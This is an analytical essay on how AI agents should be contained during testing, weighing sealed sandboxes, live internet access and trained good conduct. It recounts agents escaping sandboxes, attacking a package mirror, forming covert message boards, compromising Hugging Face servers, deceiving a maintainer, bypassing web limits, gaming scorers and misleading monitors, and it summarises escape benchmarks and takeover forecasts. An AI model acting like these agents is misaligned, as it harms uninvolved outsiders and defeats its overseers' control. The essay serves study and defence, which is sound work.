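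Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents that can't complete a task often look for some other way to succeed. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, whose models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Some of them may be solvable but very hard, but a stuck agent still has the same incentive to look for another way to succeed.

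Sealing an environment can make a task impossible. In May 2026 OpenAI unintentionally did this when it gave an agent with no internet access a spreadsheet exercise that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent searched at length for a solution, then attacked the package mirror, one of the few things it could reach, in a failed attempt to get online. Anyone who closes a connection therefore has to check that the task doesn't need it, or the agent may have a reason to try to break out.

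The remaining practices require prompts to state what is in and out of scope and a monitor to end any run that goes out of scope, so Anthropic evidently does not expect the barrier to be enough on its own.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's redesign uses virtual machines, two layers of network isolation and hardened shared services. The aim, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is that a single compromise should not "by itself" give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks.

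Each of these changes guards against a different failure of the old arrangement. The virtual machines are meant to contain an agent that takes control of its sandbox, and the second network layer is meant to contain one that defeats or alters the first. If each layer had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 times. Independence matters more than the number of layers. Two firewalls that rely on the same faulty service, or that one engineer configured from the same wrong diagram, may fail together almost as often as one fails alone.

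Hardening shared services most directly targets the July failure, when the package mirror provided a way around the barrier. Together with the ban on indirect internet access, it comes close to satisfying Lampson's rule of transitivity. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, regular automated tests of the controls, and tools that let staff halt a whole class of evaluations at once.

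These changes are expensive, and OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. In August 2026, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and other work was resuming slowly. Part of the cost comes from closing connections that engineers had opened over the years for convenience. A laboratory that had started with a sealed environment would have had fewer of these connections to find.

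### Adding openings one at a time

Supporters of sealing treat the default as a starting point, which is their reply to the usual objection that a sealed agent can't do much. The invoice agent needs a package that reads PDFs, so engineers provide that package from an internal store. If it needs exchange rates, they add a saved copy of the day's rates. If it later has to write to real suppliers, they allow messages to ten named addresses and keep payments simulated. At each step the finance manager can ask how much worse the worst outcome could be with the new connection, and engineers can remove the connection if the runs go badly.

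Sealing can also make an agent more useful, because people don't have to watch it so closely. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox, requests for permission fell by 84%. The user accepted the limits once, and the agent could then work within them mostly without interruption.

Anthropic and OpenAI handle exceptions to sealed environments in roughly the same way. If an outside test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic first works out with the testers whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope. OpenAI decides case by case whether research outside the high-risk category may fetch live pages.

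The reply is weaker when a job needs many openings, because they interact. An agent that can both read public web pages and write to suppliers may act on a stranger's text when it writes to a supplier, which it couldn't do with only one of those permissions. Ten openings make 45 pairs, so whoever approves the tenth has to consider it together with the other nine. Reviewers may also tire of requests, much as Claude Code's users did, and start approving them without weighing the justification.

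### Who holds the view, and where they stop short

The strictest supporters of sealed environments are security specialists. Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* reports experts' view that air-gapped testing, with no network link to the outside, may be essential for models with the strongest hacking abilities. Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular, quoted in Newstex's *From simulation to reality*, thinks OpenAI should have physically separated its test environment from the public internet. He also said that OpenAI did not appear to have taken "any basic measures" to isolate the model, which is too harsh given the controls OpenAI describes. But physical separation would have cut the route through the package mirror. It would also prevent outside testers from calling a model on its developer's servers, as they usually do, unless the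 developer moved the model into the air-gapped environment.

AISI likewise stopped providing internet access by default in its cyber tests, a change that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes.

Anthropic's engineers recommend designing containment into the environment first and steering the model's behavior second, but the company does not seal everything. It gives its own agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it says it would have rejected outright a year earlier. Anthropic defends this by arguing that not using capable agents also has a downside, which grows as they take on work that once needed a whole team. The August practices do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI also continue to train models to behave better, since a barrier does not change an agent's reasons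 for trying to cross it.

Anthropic has since extended the closed default beyond hacking tests. In October 2026, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company judged the real-world effects of these cases minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). A Korean-language summary on the developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026) says the cut-off applies to all internal evaluations and will last until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

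## The case for realism and live access

Cutting off the web also changes what a test measures. A criminal who uses an AI model to break into a company can search for information about the company, read other people's code and download free hacking tools. If testers deny an agent all of this, they learn only what it can do without resources that the criminal would have.

The handicap matters most when the agent fails. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success proves that a system can do at least that much. If an agent breaks into a sealed practice network, testers know it has the ability, but if it fails, they can't tell whether it lacked the skill or only a tool. The problem is worse for long attacks. Suppose an attack has five stages and the agent has a 90% chance of passing each one, or 59% overall. If one stage needs a program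 the agent can't download, and its chance there drops to 10%, the overall chance falls below 7%. Anyone who sees only the final score might conclude that the model poses little danger.

Engineers can copy tools into the sandbox in advance, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need. A skilled attacker can choose tools after looking at the target.

### Why AISI allowed internet access

Until July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access in its hacking tests to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this access as "mirroring the tools an attacker would have", and AISI expected agents to use it to download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to find out the most a model could do. Both choices were common practice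 in tests of advanced models. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, less capable generations of models, and it had some confidence in how developers had trained them. The agents had no instructions about what to avoid online. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which says the need for such instructions "was not clear in advance", partly because developers had trained these models to follow written principles. AISI was not testing "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. Its decision to leave the internet open therefore relied partly on the models' restraint.

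AISI acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved, and in July agents used the connection to attack real people. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were off too. His criticism is fair for the models AISI tested in July. The original judgement may have been reasonable for weaker models, but AISI needed to reassess it each time a stronger one arrived.

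The security specialist Bruce Schneier told Inside AI Policy that refusing to test hacking ability would be "the stupidest thing to do", because attackers will use the models anyway. That is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't show that a test needs the open internet, because builders can also make a simulated network more demanding. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But once a model always solves a range, testers can't use that range to measure how much more the model can do. They have to build a harder one, and its difficulty again depends on what they can think of.

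AISI is adding network controls to its cyber ranges and hopes they will constrain agents without making the tests too artificial.

Artificial surroundings can also distort what testers learn about an agent's willingness to cause harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the July incident by resuming the agent's task with a simulator that had no internet access. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. They also think Anthropic's Opus 5.5 may have behaved better than earlier Claude models partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. A more convincing simulation would help with this problem even if the agent had no access to real systems.

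Six of the seven models tested often continued the attack, so researchers can learn a good deal without live access. But the simulator based its replies on transcripts of the real incident, and builders have no such record for something nobody has observed yet.

### Live websites and frozen copies

Researchers who test web agents on live sites have a similar complaint about copies. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) grants that copied or cached sites make tests easier to repeat, but criticises them for missing the full complexity of real ones. A copy contains only the pages its builders chose to reproduce, as they stood on one day. An agent can score better on a copy than it would on the live site, because it may never have faced a redesigned menu or a pop-up that covers the button it needs, and because its developers may have adjusted it, deliberately or not, to the copy's fixed layout.

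*An Illusion of Progress?* (Song, Sun and Su, 2025) tested leading agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites and found signs of over-optimism. The agents did much worse than on WebVoyager, an older, widely used test. WebVoyager also uses live sites, so something else must explain the gap, such as easier tasks or more lenient scoring. This weakens the result as evidence against frozen copies. The comparison does show that live access alone doesn't make a test demanding.

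Live sites also make results harder to check. A site may change between runs, so a program that looks for last month's correct answer may mark a success as a failure. Song and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead, and it agreed with human judges about 85% of the time.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) takes the opposite approach with WebStep, a set of self-hosted sites filled with synthetic data. Because the researchers control the sites, they can track changes in each site's state throughout a run and find the step at which an agent went wrong. Copies are therefore better for diagnosing failures, though live tests remain the better way to find out whether an agent copes with the real web.

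### Work that has no effect in a copy

The other argument for live access is that an agent that buys, negotiates, publishes or answers customers achieves something only if its actions reach another party. This would be true even if simulations measured agents perfectly. When the sealed invoice job ends, the agent has settled two hundred disputes in a copy, but the finance manager's real disputes are all still open. She can use some of the results herself, for example by sending letters that the agent drafted. In a negotiation, though, each message depends on the last reply, so she would have to step in at every turn and would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

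In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider how a whole economy of agents could have useful contact with the outside. Their "sandbox economy" is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another, a much looser use of "sandbox". The permeability of its boundary is how much events inside can influence the outside, and vice versa.

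An economy of AI agents could arise by accident, as companies release agents that trade with each other, or people could design it. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast, accidental one, probably highly permeable to the human economy, unless somebody intervenes. If it were fully permeable, agents would be taking part in the human economy itself. But the researchers think a fully impermeable market "would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses at some point. They want people to choose the degree of separation deliberately, and suggest that agents in high-risk sectors may first need testing in an impermeable environment.

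In one example, two people want to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. Each has a personal agent that knows what its user cares about, such as a beach or good public transport, and a third agent handles the booking. The two personal agents bid against each other. The one that gives way is compensated in a virtual currency, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its user. The bids and compensation can stay inside the market, but the users' preferences come from outside it and the booking affects a real room.

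Goods, services and information would also cross the boundary, and money might too. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people could exchange agent currency for ordinary currency, or use it to secure a budget for computing or for actions in the real world. A separate currency would partly insulate the human economy from the agents' rapid trading, and human oversight of exchanges could insulate it further. The exchange rules also affect fairness. One proposal gives every user the same amount of agent currency so that their agents can bid for shared resources with equal purchasing power, but that equality would disappear if rich users could freely buy more.

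Crises and fraud can cross the boundary too. The paper's example of a crisis is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers largely attribute to automated trading programs reacting to each other faster than people could respond. In a permeable agent economy, a similar crash could spread to ordinary businesses and savers. Behavior that harms only other simulated traders in a closed market becomes real fraud once the market is open.

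The main difficulty is that no single actor controls permeability. The finance manager can limit her agent to ten suppliers, but she can't decide how many of those suppliers also use agents or how closely their agents depend on one another. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a collective action problem. They add that the degree of separation depends on the share of economic activity that passes through the agent markets, so a boundary that contains a crisis in a small market may fail when the market grows. An operator can still cap her direct losses, for instance by limiting payments to $5,000 a day, but that wouldn't stop the agent from cancelling the wrong order.

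### Outsiders who did not agree to take part

Live access puts some of the risk on people who never agreed to a test. The software maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive during AISI's July tests had not volunteered, and neither had the organisations in Anthropic's October disclosure. Some of the websites in Anthropic's cases belonged to US government agencies, and Claude's actions included exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. However small the effects, the testers had no right to take that chance for other people. Researchers can avoid this problem by using copied sites.

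Supporters of live access can reply that it can be narrow, monitored and reversible. For tests of hacking ability, the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and practice in shutting a test down. In the invoice job, the company permits only ten suppliers, so it could ask for consent and include only those that agree to deal with an AI. A clerk could read each message before it goes out, and the company could delay payments by a day so that she can cancel them.

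This reply depends on operators knowing what each opening allows. Anthropic reports that Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool, so the tool allowed more than its developers intended.

It also assumes that a monitor will recognise a harmful action and stop it in time. AISI's agents acted against outsiders between 25 and 28 July, and general security monitoring eventually raised the alarm. Anthropic has since built a classifier for its own tests that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model may justify its actions by wrongly reasoning that its targets are simulated, which can make its behaviour harder for a monitor to catch.

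Some effects can't be undone. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left on the site, but deleting a deceptive message doesn't undo its effect on someone who has already read it, and a volunteer can't get back the hours he spent examining malicious code.

Even if all these assumptions hold, each restriction removes some of the realism that justified the access. Criminals aren't limited to an allowlist, so if a hacking agent with ten approved sites fails, testers are left with much the same doubt as after a sealed test. A small number of closely watched runs also reveals little about rare harms. If an agent causes harm in one run in a thousand, a hundred runs will pass without harm about 90% of the time. Narrow access is therefore better suited to useful jobs with a few known counterparties than to measuring the most a hacking agent could do.

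Some developers have now moved their riskiest work further from the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models. Supporters of realism can answer that this only postpones an agent's first contact with outsiders. Without a limited live trial before release, real suppliers and websites will first encounter the agent when many customers are already using it, few of whom will watch it as closely as a tester would. This argument is persuasive for an agent that settles invoices, but less so for hacking tests, in which testers switch off safeguards that the released model would have. A live hacking test would therefore expose outsiders to a more dangerous system than they would face after release.

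## The case that agents must behave well when the walls fail

If the barrier around a sealed test fails, outsiders are exposed to whatever the agent does, just as they are in a live test. People who hold the third view therefore treat the built environment as only one layer of protection, and want the agent to behave well even if that layer fails. Part of their case comes from writers who worried about confining AI long before capable agents existed.

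### Early arguments about boxing an AI

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) called confinement "boxing" and considered an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They assumed that AI could become more intelligent than humans, and that such a system might have flawed goals and great power to pursue them. Even an Oracle would then be hard to control, because people read its answers and may act on them.

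*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others later repeated the result. The experiment shows that one person can persuade another to open an imaginary box, but not how often a machine would succeed. Persuasion does not work on a network rule, and few current sandboxes have a guard who could open them just by agreeing to.

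Persuasion matters more when another model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic used one of its monitors to review the record of an incident in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions when the record included the model's written reasoning, which described the surroundings as simulated, and about half when that reasoning was left out. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight, so an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor unintentionally.

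The other way for an agent to escape is technical. Babcock and colleagues imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities, that learns to play Super Mario Brothers to get the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. The AGI might use such a bug to set the score to 2,147,483,647, the most the game can store, and then look for flaws in the computer running the game that might allow a higher score. Its only goal would still be the score, but breaking each barrier could increase its reward.

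They expected many such systems, though not all, to try to pass their tests, take control of the test environment and look for security flaws. They also expected many to copy themselves to other computers and to want systems like themselves to continue existing. If so, the tests that reveal whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

This argument assumes that the system can find new security flaws and that its goal gives it a reason to use them. OpenAI's agents met both conditions in July 2026. The predictions about survival have less support, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own four incidents. Babcock and colleagues still recommended containment, using several overlapping barriers with alarms between them. Their requirements included stopping parallel tests from communicating and ensuring that nothing an agent stores lasts into the next test.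 A decade later, OpenAI's shared package mirror met neither of these requirements.

### A limit in principle

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no amount of engineering could make containment perfect. By their definition, people can contain a machine if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. That requires a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always works out correctly whether program *R* will harm people when given input *D*. The proof assumes that this procedure exists and derives a contradiction:

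1. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful.
2. The new program causes harm only if *T* finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the second step.
3. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

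Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best human minds, by assuming that it can run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They concede that approximate checks are still possible, with an error rate that can be as small as one likes but never zero.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the proof rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but does not stop people from understanding a particular program. Engineers regularly predict what their own software will do, and the Centre suggested they could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That suggestion does not suit a coding agent, which writes and runs programs nobody chose in advance.

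The proof still has little bearing on sandboxes. It concerns a controller that must separate harmful actions from harmless ones, whereas a sealed environment blocks all outside contact without judging it. A harness can also stop every program after an hour, so nobody needs to know whether it would have run forever. The proof also does not favour good conduct over walls, because a general procedure for certifying whether any given agent will behave well would lead to the same contradiction.

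### Conduct as a layer of defence

Anthropic's current version of the view assumes that barriers sometimes fail, but not that AI is superintelligent. The company believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, but it still holds that Claude should "behave appropriately when other layers fail". A tester can misconfigure a network at any time, and the agent's conduct is then one of the few protections left for outsiders.

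In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, calls it a "losing battle" to focus solely on securing test environments. A developer can harden its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable in six months, and if their motives have not changed, they will search for whatever holes remain. Developers can use the same new models to find holes first, as OpenAI plans to, so the agents will not necessarily escape. But developers have to find every usable hole, because an agent can get out through any one they miss.

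Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway. Instructions can still make a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of its commercial products. This safeguard is easy to add, but nobody knows how well it would work in situations OpenAI has not tested.

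Cotra's personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), goes much further. In August, she expected that frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company within about six months. Such a group could bring in newer models and weaken monitoring, and might in time control the development of later systems. One reader replied that the company should just disconnect the test machines from the internet.

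Disconnecting agents does not address Cotra's larger worry about agents that already write a company's code and maintain its servers, because that work requires connections. Her forecast is much less certain than her findings about July. By her own account, the agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and were not trying very hard to hide from people.

### Training an agent to accept a blocked task

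If agents' conduct is to be a layer of defence, developers need a way to strengthen it. The most direct evidence that training shapes conduct comes from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the code and was rewarded. OpenAI also found that agents probed infrastructure outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

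Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic produced a similar effect on purpose. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a model on 80 environments they knew were open to cheating. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in their simulations. Afterwards, it attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, according to Anthropic's assessment of the summer's incidents.

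The proposed remedy uses the same mechanism to teach the opposite behavior. Developers take an ordinary training task and make it impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. In the invoice job, a payment might need approval from a manager who is away. The agent would earn a reward for reporting that the payment is waiting, but not if it used the manager's saved password.

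A task that is accidentally impossible has the opposite effect if the scorer checks only the final result, because only agents that get around the obstacle earn any reward. Anthropic says that training environments that models can cheat in, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misconduct. In spring 2026, it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks.

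Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included early forms of a few of these blocked tasks. The second left them out and also penalized the model for asking unnecessary questions. The company had weak evidence that the blocked tasks made the model lazier, and employees found the second version much more usable. The second version did slightly worse in Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for harmful or dishonest behavior, but the gap was within the variation the company had seen between training runs. Anthropic chose the second version and now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

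A later comparison gives firmer support. Anthropic trained a second branch of Mythos 5 from a point midway through its reinforcement learning, using a larger and more varied set of alignment tasks. It then tested the models in simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Another model graded the results from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the branching point, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5, and 2.8 for the branch with more alignment tasks. Because Mythos 5 also improved without the extra tasks, they account for at most 1.3 points of the new branch's 2.4-point improvement.

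One important limit of the measure is that it grades how a model reasons about its situation, not how often it causes harm. Anthropic built the scenarios around behavior it had already seen in Mythos 5 and other models, so a good score may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. The added tasks were also varied, and Anthropic does not separate the effect of the blocked ones. There was only one branch of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

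Results for newer models suggest that a model can get better at respecting one boundary and still be poor at respecting another. In simulated coding work that a model could finish only by probing or breaking its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Yet Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in a third of runs of a simulated hacking exercise. The model running these exercises actively tried to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

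Rewarding an agent for stopping may teach it to stop too soon. Nearly a fifth of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5 involved the model inventing an excuse to give up. An invoice agent that declares a payment blocked whenever a record is hard to find would be safe but of little use. But Anthropic no longer thinks the blocked tasks were a major cause of laziness, and it is expanding them.

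### The problem of verifying good conduct

One objection is that people build walls because they cannot yet tell whether an agent will behave well. The comparison of the two Mythos 5 versions supports this objection. Anthropic tested both before choosing one and missed a difference it now considers important. Its pre-release audits also did not predict the summer's incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

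The model that Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately trained to cheat is an even harder case for auditors. It looked well behaved wherever there was no clear scorer to satisfy, and one of the researchers writes that normal behavioral tests barely show that anything is wrong with it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that two Claude models often behaved much worse in everyday use than its writer had expected from Anthropic's published test results. This is one user's impression, but it fits the other evidence.

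Supporters can reply that an imperfect second layer can still help. Suppose a misconfiguration leaves one run in 500 open to the internet, and the agent does something harmful in 80% of those runs. Harm occurs in 0.16% of all runs. If training cuts the 80% to 30%, that figure falls to 0.06%, even if no one has measured the improvement.

This calculation works for a barrier that someone left open by mistake, because the mistake has nothing to do with the agent's character. It does not work when the agent breaks through a working barrier, because that agent has already misbehaved and nobody should count on its restraint afterward. Good conduct helps prevent such escapes by making the agent less likely to attack the barrier in the first place.

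The reply supports combining good conduct with a barrier, but not removing the barrier because an agent seems to behave well, which is close to what AISI did in its hacking tests. Until auditors can detect a model like the one Qi, Wright and colleagues trained, the third view is much stronger as a demand on developers than as a reason for operators to relax their controls.

### The link to slowing frontier development

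Some people who hold this view conclude that development of the most capable models should slow down. Anthropic argues that alignment and security have to mature faster than models' capabilities, and that research on both needs time. It says a single company can put safety before speed when the two conflict, as Anthropic did when it froze its training environments, but pacing the whole field would require governments and companies to coordinate in a way that outsiders could verify. Anthropic says it wants a lawful mechanism for such coordination as soon as possible, and some of its senior leaders and many of its employees have signed a letter calling for more coordination.

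The argument for coordination rests on competition. Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 is a small example of competitive pressure, since it chose the more usable model when its tests gave no clear warning. It says it won't accept that compromise in more powerful models, but a company that refuses alone may lose customers to one that accepts it. Cotra told Axios that the field needs common rules, enforced "uniformly and fairly", and minimum standards so that models no longer have an incentive to cheat on tests.

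Outside investigators could use the extra time to run ablation tests, in which they remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to be able to do this. Such tests could show whether blocked tasks cause restraint, which Anthropic's comparison leaves partly open. But they require retraining models, which is expensive, and a slower pace would not by itself make anyone pay for them.

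Someone can accept that agents must behave well when barriers fail and still oppose a slowdown, for example because she expects more capable models to help auditors find hidden misconduct. Supporters of sealed environments have as much reason to want the time a slowdown would provide, since OpenAI was still rebuilding its sandboxes months after its agents had broken out of them.

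## Whether the walls hold against capable agents

OpenAI's agents broke out through previously unknown flaws, but barriers also fail in more ordinary ways. Engineers may leave a known weakness in place, such as an unsafe setting or outdated software. Or they may never switch the barrier on, as when Anthropic's partner left tests connected to the internet. No agent escaped in those tests, because there was no working barrier to defeat, so they aren't evidence of how strong sandboxes are.

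Updates and careful configuration remove known weaknesses. Engineers can only guard against unknown flaws by trying to find them before the agents do and by putting another barrier behind any software that might have one.

### Known weaknesses and SandboxEscapeBench

Agents have exploited careless settings since at least 2024, when OpenAI's o1 model, during a capture-the-flag task, found that it could access the control interface of the host's container software and used it to read protected files. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) mentions this case and presents SandboxEscapeBench, the first benchmark to measure systematically whether agents can break out of containers. Most of the team works at AISI, which released the benchmark in March 2026.

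In each test, an agent gets a command line inside a container with a deliberate weakness. The test's builders tell the agent in the prompt to escape, but not what the weakness is. The container runs inside a virtual machine, where a file outside the container holds a short piece of text. An agent that retrieves the text has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine.

The public version has 18 scenarios, all based on documented types of weakness. Four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that runs each container, and six the kernel. An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. Levels 1 and 2 should take less than half an hour, and AISI estimates that the hardest scenarios would take one to two hours. AISI keeps another set of scenarios private.

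Each model had five attempts at every scenario. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. The two leading models did well at levels 1 and 2, which include unsafe settings common in real developer tools, and escaped in 40% of attempts at level 3. No model escaped at levels 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

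GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. In 92% of its failures it stopped using its tools before its budget ran out, and it often asked for authorisation partway through. Its score may therefore reflect reluctance as well as a lack of skill.

These results were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every scenario. In each of its 14 failed attempts, it had crashed its own sandbox. Marchand and colleagues gave it forty times the budget they gave the earlier models, which may explain some of the improvement. Either way, the public scenarios can no longer measure how much better the next model is at escaping.

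The builders put a weakness in each container, so a perfect score does not mean that a model can escape every container. The benchmark excludes unknown flaws, escapes from the virtual machine itself, attacks on hardware and attempts to persuade staff. Nobody was watching for intruders, so the agents did not need to be stealthy, whereas in real use a crashed sandbox would probably attract attention. But the agents were simple, with no web search or lasting memory, and better-equipped ones might do more. Because the prompt told the agents to escape, the scores measure ability, not how often agents try to leave on their own.

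Engineers know how to remove weaknesses like these. Marchand and colleagues advise developers that an ordinary Docker container is not enough, and cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it. But even people building a test of sandbox escapes missed some weaknesses. During development, models found four unintended ways out, two of them through default login details that the builders had left in the virtual machine.

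### Flaws that nobody had found

Virtual machines can have unknown flaws too. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes a test he ran for the security company Trail of Bits. He asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities, to escape from the kind of virtual machine he normally uses as a sandbox, and it succeeded three times.

The model first escaped through recently published flaws in the host's kernel. Dinaburg then installed every available update, but the model escaped again through publicly known flaws whose fixes had not reached the standard software packages or that nobody had classed as security problems. Finally, he rebuilt the virtual machine software from its newest source code, and the model found several previously unknown flaws.

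Dinaburg concludes that people can no longer assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. His evidence is his own experience with one setup and a model he had told to escape. The model also worked for hours and repeatedly froze the host, forcing him to restart it by hand, which an operator might well notice. Still, doing what a careful engineer would do at each stage was not enough to contain the model.

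By April 2026, a model had already escaped its container and reached the internet. The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI (2026), recounts the case from Anthropic's documentation of Mythos Preview. A simulated user asked the model to get out of its container and send a message. The environment was supposed to allow access to only a few chosen services, but the model reached the wider internet. The researcher found out when he received an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

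### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A user had requested the escape in Anthropic's case, but nobody had at OpenAI, where the escape went through the package mirror that agents were allowed to use. OpenAI's technical report dates the first signs of trouble to the spring, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

On 12 May, a few days after the agent with the impossible spreadsheet exercise attacked the mirror, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It left a note on the mirror asking other agents for the file. Others found the note and added their own, and the mirror became a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a security flaw to do this because they shared credentials.

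By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. On the same day, agents in a separate project created a repository on Hugging Face using login details that its users had exposed online. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July attack. Most elements of the July attack were already present in May, and around that time an internal OpenAI team noticed two of them: an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

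On 26 June, agents working on the ExploitGym hacking tasks gained administrator control of the mirror. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the mirror as a message board and a way to reach other systems. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and agents stayed active on the mirror for another week.

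This activity overloaded the mirror, which became unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, staff found signs that agents had controlled it, including an unauthorised user. They took it offline, built a new one, removed the shared credentials from new work and blocked the functions that the agents had exploited. Responders had identified a message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

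That restart was probably the most important decision in the episode. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but agents with very hard hacking tasks still shared a complex service that could contact outside computers. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. Over the next five days they used previously unknown software flaws and credentials that people had left exposed online to take control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

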